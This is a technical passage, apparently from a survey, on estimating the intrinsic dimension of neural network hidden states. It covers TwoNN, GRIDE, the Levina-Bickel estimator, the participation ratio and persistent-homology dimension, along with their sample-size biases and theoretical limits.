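A mean log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20, and 0.04 gives 25. A distortion that brought every second neighbour 1% closer without moving the first neighbours would lower the mean log ratio by about 0.01, raising the estimate from 20 to about 25. In two dimensions, where the mean log ratio is 0.5, the same distortion would raise the estimate only from 2 to 2.04. A small change $\delta$ in the mean log ratio moves the estimate by about $d^2\delta$, so the sensitivity grows with the square of the dimension.

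With 1,000 independent ratios and a true dimension of 20, random sampling gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.6. Anything that systematically changes the shortest distances can cause much larger errors. In the extreme case, two hidden states are identical, so $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Repeated words can produce identical states before the first layer.

Facco and colleagues did not use the averaging formula themselves. They rearranged the cumulative distribution into the equation of a straight line,

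$$-\ln\big(1-F(\mu)\big) = d\,\ln\mu,$$

and estimated $d$ as its slope:

1. Compute $\mu_i$ for every point and sort the values from smallest to largest.
2. Estimate $F$ at the $i$-th value as $i/N$.
3. Plot $-\ln(1-i/N)$ against $\ln\mu_i$.
4. Discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios.
5. Fit a line through the origin to the rest and read off its slope.

The fourth step removes the largest ratios because a least-squares line through the origin gives the most weight to the points farthest from it. In a test cloud of 2,500 points with a true dimension of 20 and many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 before this step and 22.16 after it. The step made little difference for a uniform cloud in 14 dimensions, with estimates of 14.09 and 13.91. For a rolled-up sheet, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

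Discarding ratios is safe only in the line-fitting version, because each remaining point keeps its rank among all $N$ ratios and so stays on the same line. In the averaging formula, removing the largest 10% lowers the mean log ratio by about a quarter even on perfect data, so a true dimension of 20 would be estimated as about 27.

Hadfield gives two more versions of TwoNN. One computes a slope for each point and averages the slopes. The other uses only the median ratio, $\mu$, and estimates the dimension as $\ln 2/\ln\mu$. All these versions agree on a large sample that satisfies the assumptions, but hidden states may not satisfy them, so a paper that reports a TwoNN estimate should also give the version and the share of ratios discarded.

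### GRIDE: reaching farther out

TwoNN is vulnerable to noise because it uses such a small neighbourhood. A transformer with no randomness in its layers always computes the same hidden state for the same text, so "noise" here mostly means small variations that the researcher does not want to count, along with rounding error. Tiny variations in each coordinate can add up to a large total. For example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves a point by about 0.64.

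Facco and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a large molecule. If all $N$ of its atoms can move, the set of its possible shapes has $3N$ dimensions, and an ideal estimator with unlimited data would return that number. But most of those movements are extremely restricted, and a chemist wants to know how many directions allow substantial movement. That count depends on the scale at which one looks.

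With TwoNN, the way to look at a larger scale is to discard points at random, which leaves the remaining neighbours farther apart. The cost is that most of the data goes unused. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, developed GRIDE to avoid this. It keeps every point but compares the distances to two neighbours farther out, usually the $k$-th and the $2k$-th:

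$$\mu = \frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}$$

Under constant density, the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour is made of $k$ such volumes, and the shell from there to the $2k$-th neighbour is made of another $k$. The inner ball's share of the total volume is $\mu^{-d}$, so this share follows a beta distribution that is symmetric around one half. Rewriting the distribution in terms of $\mu$ gives

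$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}},$$

where $B(k,k)$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$. With $k=1$ this is the Pareto law of TwoNN. For larger $k$, the share is almost always close to one half, so the ratio is close to $2^{1/d}$, or 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.028 in 25.

No simple formula gives the most likely $d$ when $k$ is greater than 1. The program has to solve

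$$\frac{N}{d} + (k-1)\sum_i\frac{\mu_i^d\ln\mu_i}{\mu_i^d-1} - (2k-1)\sum_i\ln\mu_i = 0,$$

which is easy to do numerically because the likelihood has a single peak. The peak also becomes sharper with $k$. As *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates, the distributions of $\mu$ for different dimensions overlap less and less as the neighbours get farther out.

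The Levina-Bickel estimator can also use a large neighbourhood, but it uses every distance up to the $k$-th. Neighbourhoods around different points then share many members, so their log ratios are not independent. GRIDE uses only two distances per point, which reduces this overlap. In tests by Denti and colleagues on 1,000 noisy points, GRIDE estimates moved away from the inflated small-scale values faster than Levina-Bickel estimates did.

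### Looking for a plateau

To choose a scale, researchers compute GRIDE for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, plot the results, and look for a range of $k$ over which the estimates hardly change. They report the value on this plateau as the dimension. Denti and colleagues tried a range of scales on 5,000 points from a spiral curve in three-dimensional space. The curve itself has dimension 1, but they added noise to every coordinate.

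| Estimator | Points kept | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN | 50 | 1st and 2nd | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN | 5 | 1st and 2nd | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
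| GRIDE | 5,000 | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

GRIDE does reach the right answer, but only with neighbourhoods that hold 30% of the cloud. Someone who didn't know the true dimension would have little reason to prefer that row. The only stable values in the table are the ones near 3, at the smallest scales, where the estimators are measuring the noise. The confidence intervals don't help either, since they describe the sampling error on the assumption that the model is correct. The interval from 2.69 to 2.71 is very narrow and nowhere near 1. (On a longer spiral with less noise, GRIDE did level off around 1.)

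Large neighbourhoods also cause problems, because they can take in other parts of a curved shape, like the neighbouring turns of the helix, and may reach the edge of the cloud, beyond which there are no more points. Denti and colleagues tested uniform clouds of 10,000 points in 2 to 10 dimensions, and the estimates all fell towards 1 as the $2k$-th neighbour approached the farthest point in the cloud.

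Clusters can distort the estimate at intermediate scales. In two-dimensional projections, the final-layer states of all six models in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* form clusters. Suppose each cluster has 100 points and a radius of about 1, and the next cluster is 10 units away. The 64th neighbour is then about 1 unit away and the 128th about 10, and this tenfold ratio gives an estimated dimension of 0.3 regardless of the dimension inside each cluster.

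On real data, the estimate may or may not plateau. Facco and colleagues applied TwoNN to images of the handwritten digit 2 and found a plateau at 13.4 for subsamples of 300 to 500 images. With all 1,032 images, noise pushed the estimate higher. For simulated movements of a small RNA molecule, the estimate was still rising slowly with all 9,512 configurations.

Studies of language models also differ in how they choose the scale. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follows Cheng and colleagues in choosing $k$ from a range where the estimate is stable, and does so separately for each model and training checkpoint. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) takes the $k$ at which the average estimate over all layers settles at its maximum. Choosing the maximum avoids the downward bias of very large neighbourhoods, but noise also raises estimates, so on the noisy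 spiral this rule would select an estimate near 3. Under either rule, estimates for two checkpoints measured at different $k$ may differ partly because of the change in scale, so it helps to see how the estimate varies with $k$ for both.

*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) chooses the neighbourhood size separately for each point, balancing resistance to noise against the need for constant density within the neighbourhood.

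### Combining the local estimates

The Levina-Bickel formula gives one estimate per point, and researchers have to combine thousands of these into a single number. Suppose five points have local estimates of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60. Their arithmetic mean is 23.4 and their median is 15. The harmonic mean, which averages the inverses and then inverts the result, is

$$\frac{5}{\frac1{10}+\frac1{12}+\frac1{15}+\frac1{20}+\frac1{60}} \approx 15.8.$$

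All three summarise the same distances, yet the arithmetic mean is almost 50% higher than the harmonic mean because of one point.

Levina and Bickel used the arithmetic mean. As Denti and colleagues recount, MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out in a 2005 comment that this does not follow from the likelihood. If every point has the same dimension, we should add up the log-likelihoods of all the points and find the single $d$ that maximises the sum. The result is

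$$\hat d = \frac{N(k-1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\big(T_k(x_i)/T_j(x_i)\big)},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the local estimates. With $k=2$ it becomes the averaging formula for TwoNN.

The difference arises even without outliers or bad data and when every assumption holds, because the local estimates are skewed, with a long upper tail. For a true dimension of 20 and a very large number of points, the exponential distribution of the log ratios implies the following values.

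| Neighbours ($k$) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no finite limit | 28.9 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 23.8 | 20 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 21.1 | 20.4 | 20 |

Levina and Bickel noticed that their estimates were unreasonably high for very small $k$, and attributed this to the approximation not yet holding there. The table suggests that much of the excess came from using the arithmetic mean. Levina and Bickel also mention the option of dividing by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ in the local formula, which would correct the arithmetic mean for every $k$ above 2.

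Recent papers differ on how to average local estimates into a global one. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) identifies the harmonic mean as the correct global maximum-likelihood estimate, and *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) uses it. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) applied the Levina-Bickel estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE to 28 language models and mostly found dimensions between 5 and 37. They present the arithmetic and harmonic means as alternatives for averaging the Levina-Bickel estimates and caution that all such estimates are noisy.

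The choice of pooling rule can affect comparisons between estimators. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the Levina-Bickel estimates are slightly higher than the TwoNN estimates at every layer after the initial embedding. The paper attributes the gap to a known finite-sample bias. Arithmetic averaging would produce a gap in the same direction, so the pooling rule needs checking before anyone attributes the gap to the hidden states.

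The harmonic mean of the local estimates is the right choice only if the cloud has the same dimension everywhere. If half the points lie on a 5-dimensional surface and the other half on a 50-dimensional one, perfect local estimates have a harmonic mean of about 9 and an arithmetic mean of 27.5. Neither number describes any part of the cloud, so a histogram of the local estimates would be more informative.

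### Persistent-homology dimension

A third family of methods, alongside variance counts and nearest-neighbour ratios, measures how the length of a network connecting the points grows as more points are added. Persistent homology tracks the shape of a cloud of points as larger and larger gaps between them are filled in. Each point starts as a separate piece, and the pieces gradually merge. The gap lengths at which they merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points.

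If $n$ points fill a $d$-dimensional region, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ edges, so its total length grows roughly as

$$E(n) \propto n \cdot n^{-1/d} = n^{1-1/d}.$$

To estimate $d$, one draws random subsamples of different sizes $n$, computes the tree length $E$ for each, and fits a line to $\ln E$ against $\ln n$. If the slope is $\kappa$, the dimension is $1/(1-\kappa)$. This method is also sensitive to small errors in the slope, since a slope of 0.90 gives a dimension of 10 and a slope of 0.89 gives 9.1.

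Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, used this method to distinguish human writing from machine writing. They ran each text of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, an older language model that reads a text in both directions, and treated the vectors for its tokens as one cloud of points. English texts written by people had an average dimension between 9 and 10, while texts from the language models of the time averaged about 8.

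The measured dimension depends on the estimator. For the same human-written Wikipedia articles, the persistent-homology dimension averaged 9.5 and the Levina-Bickel estimate averaged 11.8. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) found a similar gap for Hindi, with 6 to 7 by persistent homology and 9 to 10 by Levina-Bickel.

A detector can work with either scale because it needs only a consistent difference between human and generated text. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught 40% of GPT-3.5 texts using persistent homology and 47% using Levina-Bickel. After software had paraphrased the texts, it caught 41% and 33% respectively. The difference can reverse, however. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that text generated at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random, had a higher average dimension than human writing.

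With only a few hundred points per text, the line fit is unstable. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that estimates from an earlier version of the algorithm varied by up to 35% between random seeds and could be negative. They reduced the problem by repeating the sampling and averaging the results.

### Assumptions, settings and cost

Computing time is rarely a reason to choose one nearest-neighbour method over another. Comparing every pair among 10,000 hidden states of width 4,096 takes about 200 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds, and all three methods can use the same distances. All three tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high and there are few points.

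| Estimator | Main assumptions | Free settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levina-Bickel | Flat surface and constant density out to the $k$-th neighbour | $k$ or a range of $k$; pooling rule | Finding $k$ neighbours per point |
| TwoNN | Flat surface and constant density out to the second neighbour; one dimension for the whole cloud | Averaging formula or line fit; share of ratios discarded; subsample size | Finding two neighbours per point |
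| GRIDE | Flat surface and constant density out to the $2k$-th neighbour; one dimension for the whole cloud | $k$; rule for identifying a plateau | Finding $2k$ neighbours per point, then a short numerical search for each $k$ |
| Persistent-homology dimension | Tree length follows a power law over the chosen sample sizes | Subsample sizes; number of repeats; power applied to edge lengths (1 in the formula above) | Building a spanning tree for every subsample and repeat |

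## How the number of samples changes the estimate: tests where the true dimension is known

Adding prompts usually raises the dimension estimate, even though the model has not changed. To measure how much it rises, researchers need data whose true dimension they already know, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical results and synthetic point clouds.

### The participation ratio

Chun and colleagues derived an approximate law for the participation ratio of a matrix with $P$ rows, one per input, and $Q$ columns, one per neuron. For hidden states, $P$ is the number of prompts and $Q$ the number of coordinates. Let $\gamma$ be the true value, which unlimited inputs and neurons would give, and $\hat\gamma$ the value computed from the matrix. Then on average

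$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Electrical resistors in parallel combine in the same way, so the estimate lies below the smallest of the three numbers.

Suppose the true value is 100 and $Q$ is 4,096. With 164 prompts, the right-hand side is about 0.0163 and the estimate is about 61. With 5,000 prompts the estimate is about 96, so two researchers measuring the same layer of the same model could get estimates that differ by more than 50%. Small samples also shrink the measured differences between models. If a second model had a true value of 200, 164 prompts would give an estimate of about 88, which is only 1.4 times the first model's estimate instead of twice as large.

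The term $1/P$ comes from comparing states with themselves. If states have length 1 and are scattered around the origin, the true participation ratio is the inverse of the average squared dot product between two independently drawn states, so a ratio of 100 means an average of 0.01. The usual calculation averages over all $P^2$ ordered pairs, including the $P$ pairs that consist of a state and itself, whose squared dot product is 1. With 164 prompts and a true ratio of 100, the 164 self-pairs add 164 to the sum, and the other 26,732 pairs add about 267. Dividing by all 26,896 pairs gives an average of 0.016, which lowers the estimate to about 62. Repeated columns have the same effect and account for the term $1/Q$.

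Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over pairs with different indices. Centring makes the formula longer because the mean is computed from the same states, so the corrected version averages over sets of up to four different states. Subtracting the repeated terms from ordinary sums gives these averages in about the same time as the uncorrected calculation. After the correction, the numerator and denominator are each unbiased. Their ratio still has a small bias, but Chun and colleagues show that it is negligible in most cases.

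The simple law assumes that all rows have about the same length, and so do all columns. Without that assumption, $P$ becomes $P\psi$, where

$$\psi = \frac{\langle \ell^2\rangle^2}{\langle \ell^4\rangle},$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of a state, and the angle brackets denote averages over states. If one state in a hundred is ten times as long as the rest, $\psi$ is about 0.04. For this purpose, 5,000 states with this mix of lengths are equivalent to about 200 states of equal length.

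Chun and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. They gave each input and each neuron a random vector of 50 numbers, and set each neuron's response to an input to the dot product of their two vectors plus a little noise. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29. The corrected estimator recovered 50 across wide ranges of input and neuron counts, with a very small bias when either count was very low.

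They also tested Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Kazakh. They took the hidden state of each sentence's last token, measured the dimension separately for each language, and averaged the results. At the last layer, they drew 50 subsamples at each of several sizes. The uncorrected estimate was much too low for small subsamples, while the corrected one hardly depended on the number of sentences. Correcting only for repeated columns made almost no difference, because all 4,096 coordinates were available. The true dimension for Llama 3 is unknown, so this test could check only whether the corrected estimate is stable.

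With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimates were far too low but still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, as the corrected ones did. The overall profile survived because the law adds the same $1/P$ to the reciprocal of the dimension at every layer, which keeps the layers in order but compresses the differences between them. True values of 50 and 100 would come out as about 24 and 32. Chun and colleagues found that the corrected profile had finer features that the uncorrected one did not show.

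### d95 and a cloud with no structure

d95 has no equally simple law, because it depends on the whole spectrum, but we can work it out for a useful null model. Take points from a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, with the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The population d95 is 3,892, but a sample of 500 points gives a d95 of roughly 450.

Most of the shortfall comes from the limit on rank, which caps d95 at 475 for 500 points. d95 would reach that cap if the sample's 499 non-zero eigenvalues were equal. Random points in so many dimensions lie almost at right angles to one another, and each adds a similar amount of variance in a new direction, but chance alignments make some eigenvalues larger and others smaller. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law from random-matrix theory, the eigenvalues spread between about $(1-\sqrt{N/D})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{N/D})^2$ times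 their average, or from 0.42 to 1.82 here. The larger ones account for more of the variance, so only 450 are needed to reach 95%.

When there are more points than dimensions, the number of points no longer limits the rank, but the sample eigenvalues are still spread out. With 5,000 points, they range from about 0.01 to 3.6, although every true eigenvalue is 1. The smallest third together account for only 5% of the variance, so d95 is about 2,730.

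| Points | d95 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 446 |
| 5,000 | 2,730 | 2,252 |
| 50,000 | 3,740 | 3,786 |
| Unlimited | 3,892 | 4,096 |

(The last column uses $1/P + 1/\gamma$. It needs no separate term for $Q$, because the true value of 4,096 already refers to this set of coordinates.)

If the Gaussian cloud had 8,192 dimensions instead, its population d95 would double to 7,783, but the value from 500 points would rise only from 450 to about 460. We therefore learn little about the model from a d95 close to the null value, but more from a much lower one. If 500 hidden states gave a d95 of 120, their variance would have to be concentrated in far fewer directions than the Gaussian cloud's, although the population value could still be well above 120.

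Real hidden states vary more in some coordinates than in others, so a null model with equal variances may be too easy to beat. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, by Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, describes an alternative that shuffles each column of the data matrix independently, which keeps the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. Like standardising, shuffling depends on the choice of axes.

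### Why neighbour distances fall short in high dimensions

A researcher needs about nine prompts per dimension to bring the participation ratio within 10% of its true value, if the states have similar lengths. For nearest-neighbour estimators, the number of prompts needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle made this argument about an older method, the correlation dimension, which measures how the number of pairs of points closer than $r$ grows with $r$. A cloud of $N$ points has about $N^2/2$ pairs. If it has diameter $L$ and dimension $d$, a fraction of roughly $(r/L)^d$ of the pairs are closer than $r$. There have to be some such pairs to count, so $N^2(r/L)^d$ must be at least about 1, which gives

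$$d \lesssim \frac{2\ln N}{\ln(L/r)}.$$

With 10,000 points and $r$ equal to a tenth of the diameter, the method cannot return more than 8. Finding pairs that close in a 20-dimensional cloud would take about 10 billion points. Binnie and colleagues object that the argument assumes the number of pairs within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$ all the way up to the diameter, which doesn't generally hold, so the bound is better treated as a rough guide than a strict limit.

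This limit does not apply to TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator, since every point has a nearest neighbour, but in high dimensions that neighbour is far away. If $N$ points fill a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the distance from a central point to its nearest neighbour is about $R\,N^{-1/d}$. With 10,000 points, this is 1% of the radius in two dimensions, 63% in 20 and 88% in 70. Both estimators assume that each neighbourhood is small, flat and constant in density, and neighbourhoods this large do not meet that assumption. In 20 dimensions, it would take $10^{20}$ points to bring the nearest neighbour within 10% of the radius.

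Points near the edge of the cloud make this worse, because they have no neighbours on one side. In a 20-dimensional ball, 88% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the radius.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) shows how large the errors become by comparing ten estimators on 24 point clouds of known dimension. It averages the results over up to 20 random samples of each cloud. The table gives a selection of these averages. Local PCA finds the principal components of each point's neighbourhood and counts the large ones. DANCo uses the distances to neighbours and the angles between them, and calibrates the result on simulated data.

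| Cloud | True dimension | TwoNN | Levina-Bickel | DANCo | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius band | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Hypercube | 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Hypercube | 17 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Hypercube | 24 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Hypercube | 70 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

TwoNN's estimate is 9% too low for the 10-dimensional hypercube, 22% too low at 24 dimensions and 43% too low at 70. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports a similar result for samples of 500 points. TwoNN did best overall on low-dimensional shapes but underestimated the dimension of high-dimensional ones, for which local PCA and DANCo were more accurate. Binnie and colleagues found that most estimators start to become less reliable at about six dimensions. Many published values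 for hidden states lie between 10 and 40, where these methods are least reliable.

Binnie and colleagues warn that corrections such as switching to DANCo, or scaling up every TwoNN estimate by the factor that the hypercubes suggest, work only if the data resemble the clouds used for calibration. They also tested estimators on sets of rotation matrices, a curved shape absent from the standard benchmark, and found that they often overestimated the dimension. The correlation dimension was accurate there without correction, so adjusting it upwards would have introduced an error. We don't know whether clouds of hidden states behave more like hypercubes or more like rotation matrices.

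Local PCA cannot give an estimate above $k$, the number of neighbours, because $k$ points around a centre span at most $k$ directions. The estimate also depends on the rule for deciding which components are large. Binnie and colleagues tried eight rules on 5,000 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, with 80 neighbours per point, and got estimates from 1 to 20.

Noise, by contrast, raises nearest-neighbour estimates. Chun and colleagues built a local version of their corrected participation ratio, which uses only the points within a chosen radius of each point. On a noisy artificial point cloud, it recovered the true local dimension at the smallest usable radius, while TwoNN's estimate was much too high and the uncorrected local version's was too low. To remove the noise, however, their method needs two independent noisy recordings of every point, which a deterministic transformer cannot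 produce.

### Subsampling in a vision transformer

A biased estimate can still rank layers correctly. Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues (2025) checked this for models trained on images in *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification*. They cut each time series, such as a heart recording, into segments, stacked the segments into a grey-scale picture, and fed the picture to a vision transformer without further training. At each layer, they averaged the model's vectors over all tokens to get one point per time series. For each of 128 datasets, they measured the dimension of these points and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

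Classification worked best with layers between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, and the best layers had the highest or second-highest TwoNN estimate. The correlation between dimension and accuracy averaged 0.70 across the three models in the main comparison. Because TwoNN estimates rise with the number of points, Roschmann and colleagues recomputed them using all $N$ points of each dataset, then $N/2$, $N/4$ and $N/8$. The same layer had the highest estimate at every sample size. Their conclusion about which layers to use depends only on how the layers rank, so this test supports it despite the bias, but gives less support to the estimated values themselves.

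They also counted the principal components needed for 95% of the variance. In DINOv2, a model trained only on images, the count peaked once, in the middle layers, where classification was most accurate. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, it peaked twice, and accuracy was highest at the first peak. Choosing the layer with the highest count could therefore give the wrong layer in those two models. The counts also need to be checked by subsampling, because they are averages over datasets with training sets of 16 to 8,926 time series, and the limit on rank is far lower for the small sets.

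### Plotting the estimate against N

The practical test is to estimate the dimension on random subsamples of, say, $N/8$, $N/4$ and $N/2$ points, then on all $N$, and plot the estimate against the number of points. Each size below $N$ needs several draws, so that the plot shows the scatter between draws as well as the trend.

Repeating draws of a single size is common, but it can't reveal the bias. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, applied the Levina-Bickel estimator to hidden states of GPT-2 models and took the median over several random subsamples. This gave dimensions of 23 for simple children's stories, 32 for Wikipedia articles and 45 for varied web text. The median protects against an unlucky draw, but if every subsample is too small, all the estimates will be too low and may still agree closely. In the benchmark above,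 the Levina-Bickel estimator returned 35.7 for a 70-dimensional cloud, so a true value well above 45 for the web text would not be surprising. The bias matters here because the paper's theory uses the dimension to predict how fast a model's error falls as its size grows, with an exponent inversely proportional to the dimension.

For the participation ratio, the curve can also give a corrected value. If the law holds, a plot of $1/\hat\gamma$ against $1/P$ is a straight line, and its height at $1/P = 0$ is the inverse of the value for unlimited prompts. Suppose 250 prompts give 71.4 and 500 give 83.3. The inverses are 0.014 and 0.012, a drop of 0.002. Each further halving of $1/P$ lowers the inverse by half as much as the one before, so it approaches 0.010, and the value for unlimited prompts is 100. Unequal lengths make the line steeper but don't change its height at $1/P = 0$, so the method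 still works as long as the law holds.

Other estimators lack such a simple line, and their curves take several shapes. Binnie and colleagues measured the persistent-homology dimension of the benchmark clouds at four sample sizes:

| Cloud | True dimension | 625 points | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicoid (a spiral ramp) | 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Curved paraboloid | 9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
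| Hypercube | 24 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Hypercube | 70 | 40.3 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

The helicoid's estimate falls to the right answer as the sample grows, probably because in a sparse sample many neighbours lie on the next turn of the ramp. The paraboloid's estimate is still rising at 5,000 points, which at least suggests that the true value is higher. The hypercubes are more worrying because their curves can look flat while the estimates are far too low. The 70-dimensional hypercube's estimate is about 30 too low, yet it changes by only 1.3 between 625 and 5,000 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.3 across individual samples of 625 points. The 24-dimensional hypercube's estimate rises by about 0.2 each time the sample doubles. At that rate, it would need more than 20 further doublings, or over five billion points, to reach 24.

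A flat curve is therefore necessary for a reliable estimate, but not sufficient. Some programs extrapolate the curve to an unlimited sample, which assumes that the estimate would converge to the true dimension and that the available sample sizes already show the trend. A more informative test is to run the same estimator, with the same settings and number of points, on artificial clouds of several known dimensions. If clouds of 40 and 70 dimensions give similar values, the estimate from the hidden states cannot be used to distinguish those dimensions either.

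If the curve for d95 or the participation ratio is still rising at the largest $N$, the value there is best reported as a lower limit, together with $N$. A rising TwoNN curve has two possible causes. Adding points reduces the errors from edges and curvature, and it also brings the nearest neighbours closer, down to distances at which noise adds dimensions. GRIDE can help separate these causes. If $k$ doubles whenever $N$ doubles, the neighbourhoods keep roughly the same radius, so any remaining change comes from the sampling rather than the scale.

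Comparing two models at the same $N$ removes the crudest error, but it may still rank them wrongly while the estimates are rising with $N$. Suppose one model has a true participation ratio of 100 and states of equal length, and another has a true value of 150 but states that vary so much in length that $\psi$ is 0.3. Ignoring the small term for $Q$, the estimates from 164 prompts are 62 for the first model and 37 for the second. They are equal at about 700 prompts, and at 5,000 they are 98 and 136.

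## What theorems say the numbers can mean

Nearest-neighbour estimators return values that are too low when the true dimension is high. Researchers often treat each estimate as a lower bound and assume that the error affects every layer similarly, so that a layer with a higher estimate still has a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that even this comparison fails. They prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next, yet estimates rise through the early layers of almost every network measured.

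Their main proof concerns the pointwise dimension. Imagine a cloud with unlimited points, and let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of them that lie within distance $r$ of a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}.$$

This limit is $d$ if the share shrinks in proportion to $r^d$. The Levina-Bickel estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE all converge to the limit as the amount of data grows without bound and the neighbourhoods keep shrinking.

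### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A map is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that no two points end up more than $L$ times as far apart as they started. Suppose a layer of this kind sends $x$ to $y$. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ then lands within $L\rho$ of $y$, so the ball around $y$ holds at least as large a share of the cloud as the ball around $x$ did. Writing $\nu$ for shares of the new cloud,

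$$\nu(B(y,L\rho)) \ge \mu(B(x,\rho)).$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\ln(L\rho)$. This is negative for small radii, so the inequality changes direction:

$$\frac{\ln\nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\ln(L\rho)} \le \frac{\ln\mu(B(x,\rho))}{\ln\rho+\ln L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\ln\rho$ goes to minus infinity and the constant $\ln L$ becomes negligible next to it. The left side then becomes the dimension at $y$, and the right side becomes the dimension at $x$. A Lipschitz map can therefore bend or fold a line, but it can't raise the line's dimension from one to two.

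Matrix multiplications, the usual activation functions, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. For self-attention, no single $L$ covers all possible inputs. Schulte and Rügamer address this in an appendix by restricting the inputs to a bounded set. Attention is Lipschitz on any such set, so the theorem holds there. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) finds that on real text the local Lipschitz constant grows roughly as the fourth root of the sequence length, so it roughly doubles when the text becomes 16 times as long.

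Schulte and Rügamer also confirmed that TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator are biased downward, using 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias, and for a 50-dimensional ball, the number of surrounding coordinates hardly affected it. The bias alone could still leave layers correctly ranked by dimension. But if the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, estimates that rise also rank the layers wrongly. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension.

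The theorem applies at each point separately, so it still holds when the data mix different kinds of input, each on its own surface. The rise also doesn't require mixing categories, since Schulte and Rügamer found it within single categories of photographs for ResNet-34, an image-recognition network.

### Text has dimension zero

A language model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so one could in principle list all possible prompts. The hidden states they produce can therefore be listed too, and any set of points that can be listed has dimension zero.

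Suppose a particular hidden state occurs with probability $c > 0$. A ball of radius $r$ around it contains a share $\mu$ of the cloud that never falls below $c$, however small $r$ is. As $r$ shrinks, $\ln\mu$ is at least $\ln c$ while $\ln r$ goes to minus infinity, so the quotient $\ln\mu / \ln r$ in the definition goes to zero. This happens at every layer of every language model.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to images, even though a digital photograph is also a finite list of numbers. They regard the pixels as an approximation to light, which varies continuously, whereas nothing lies halfway between two words.

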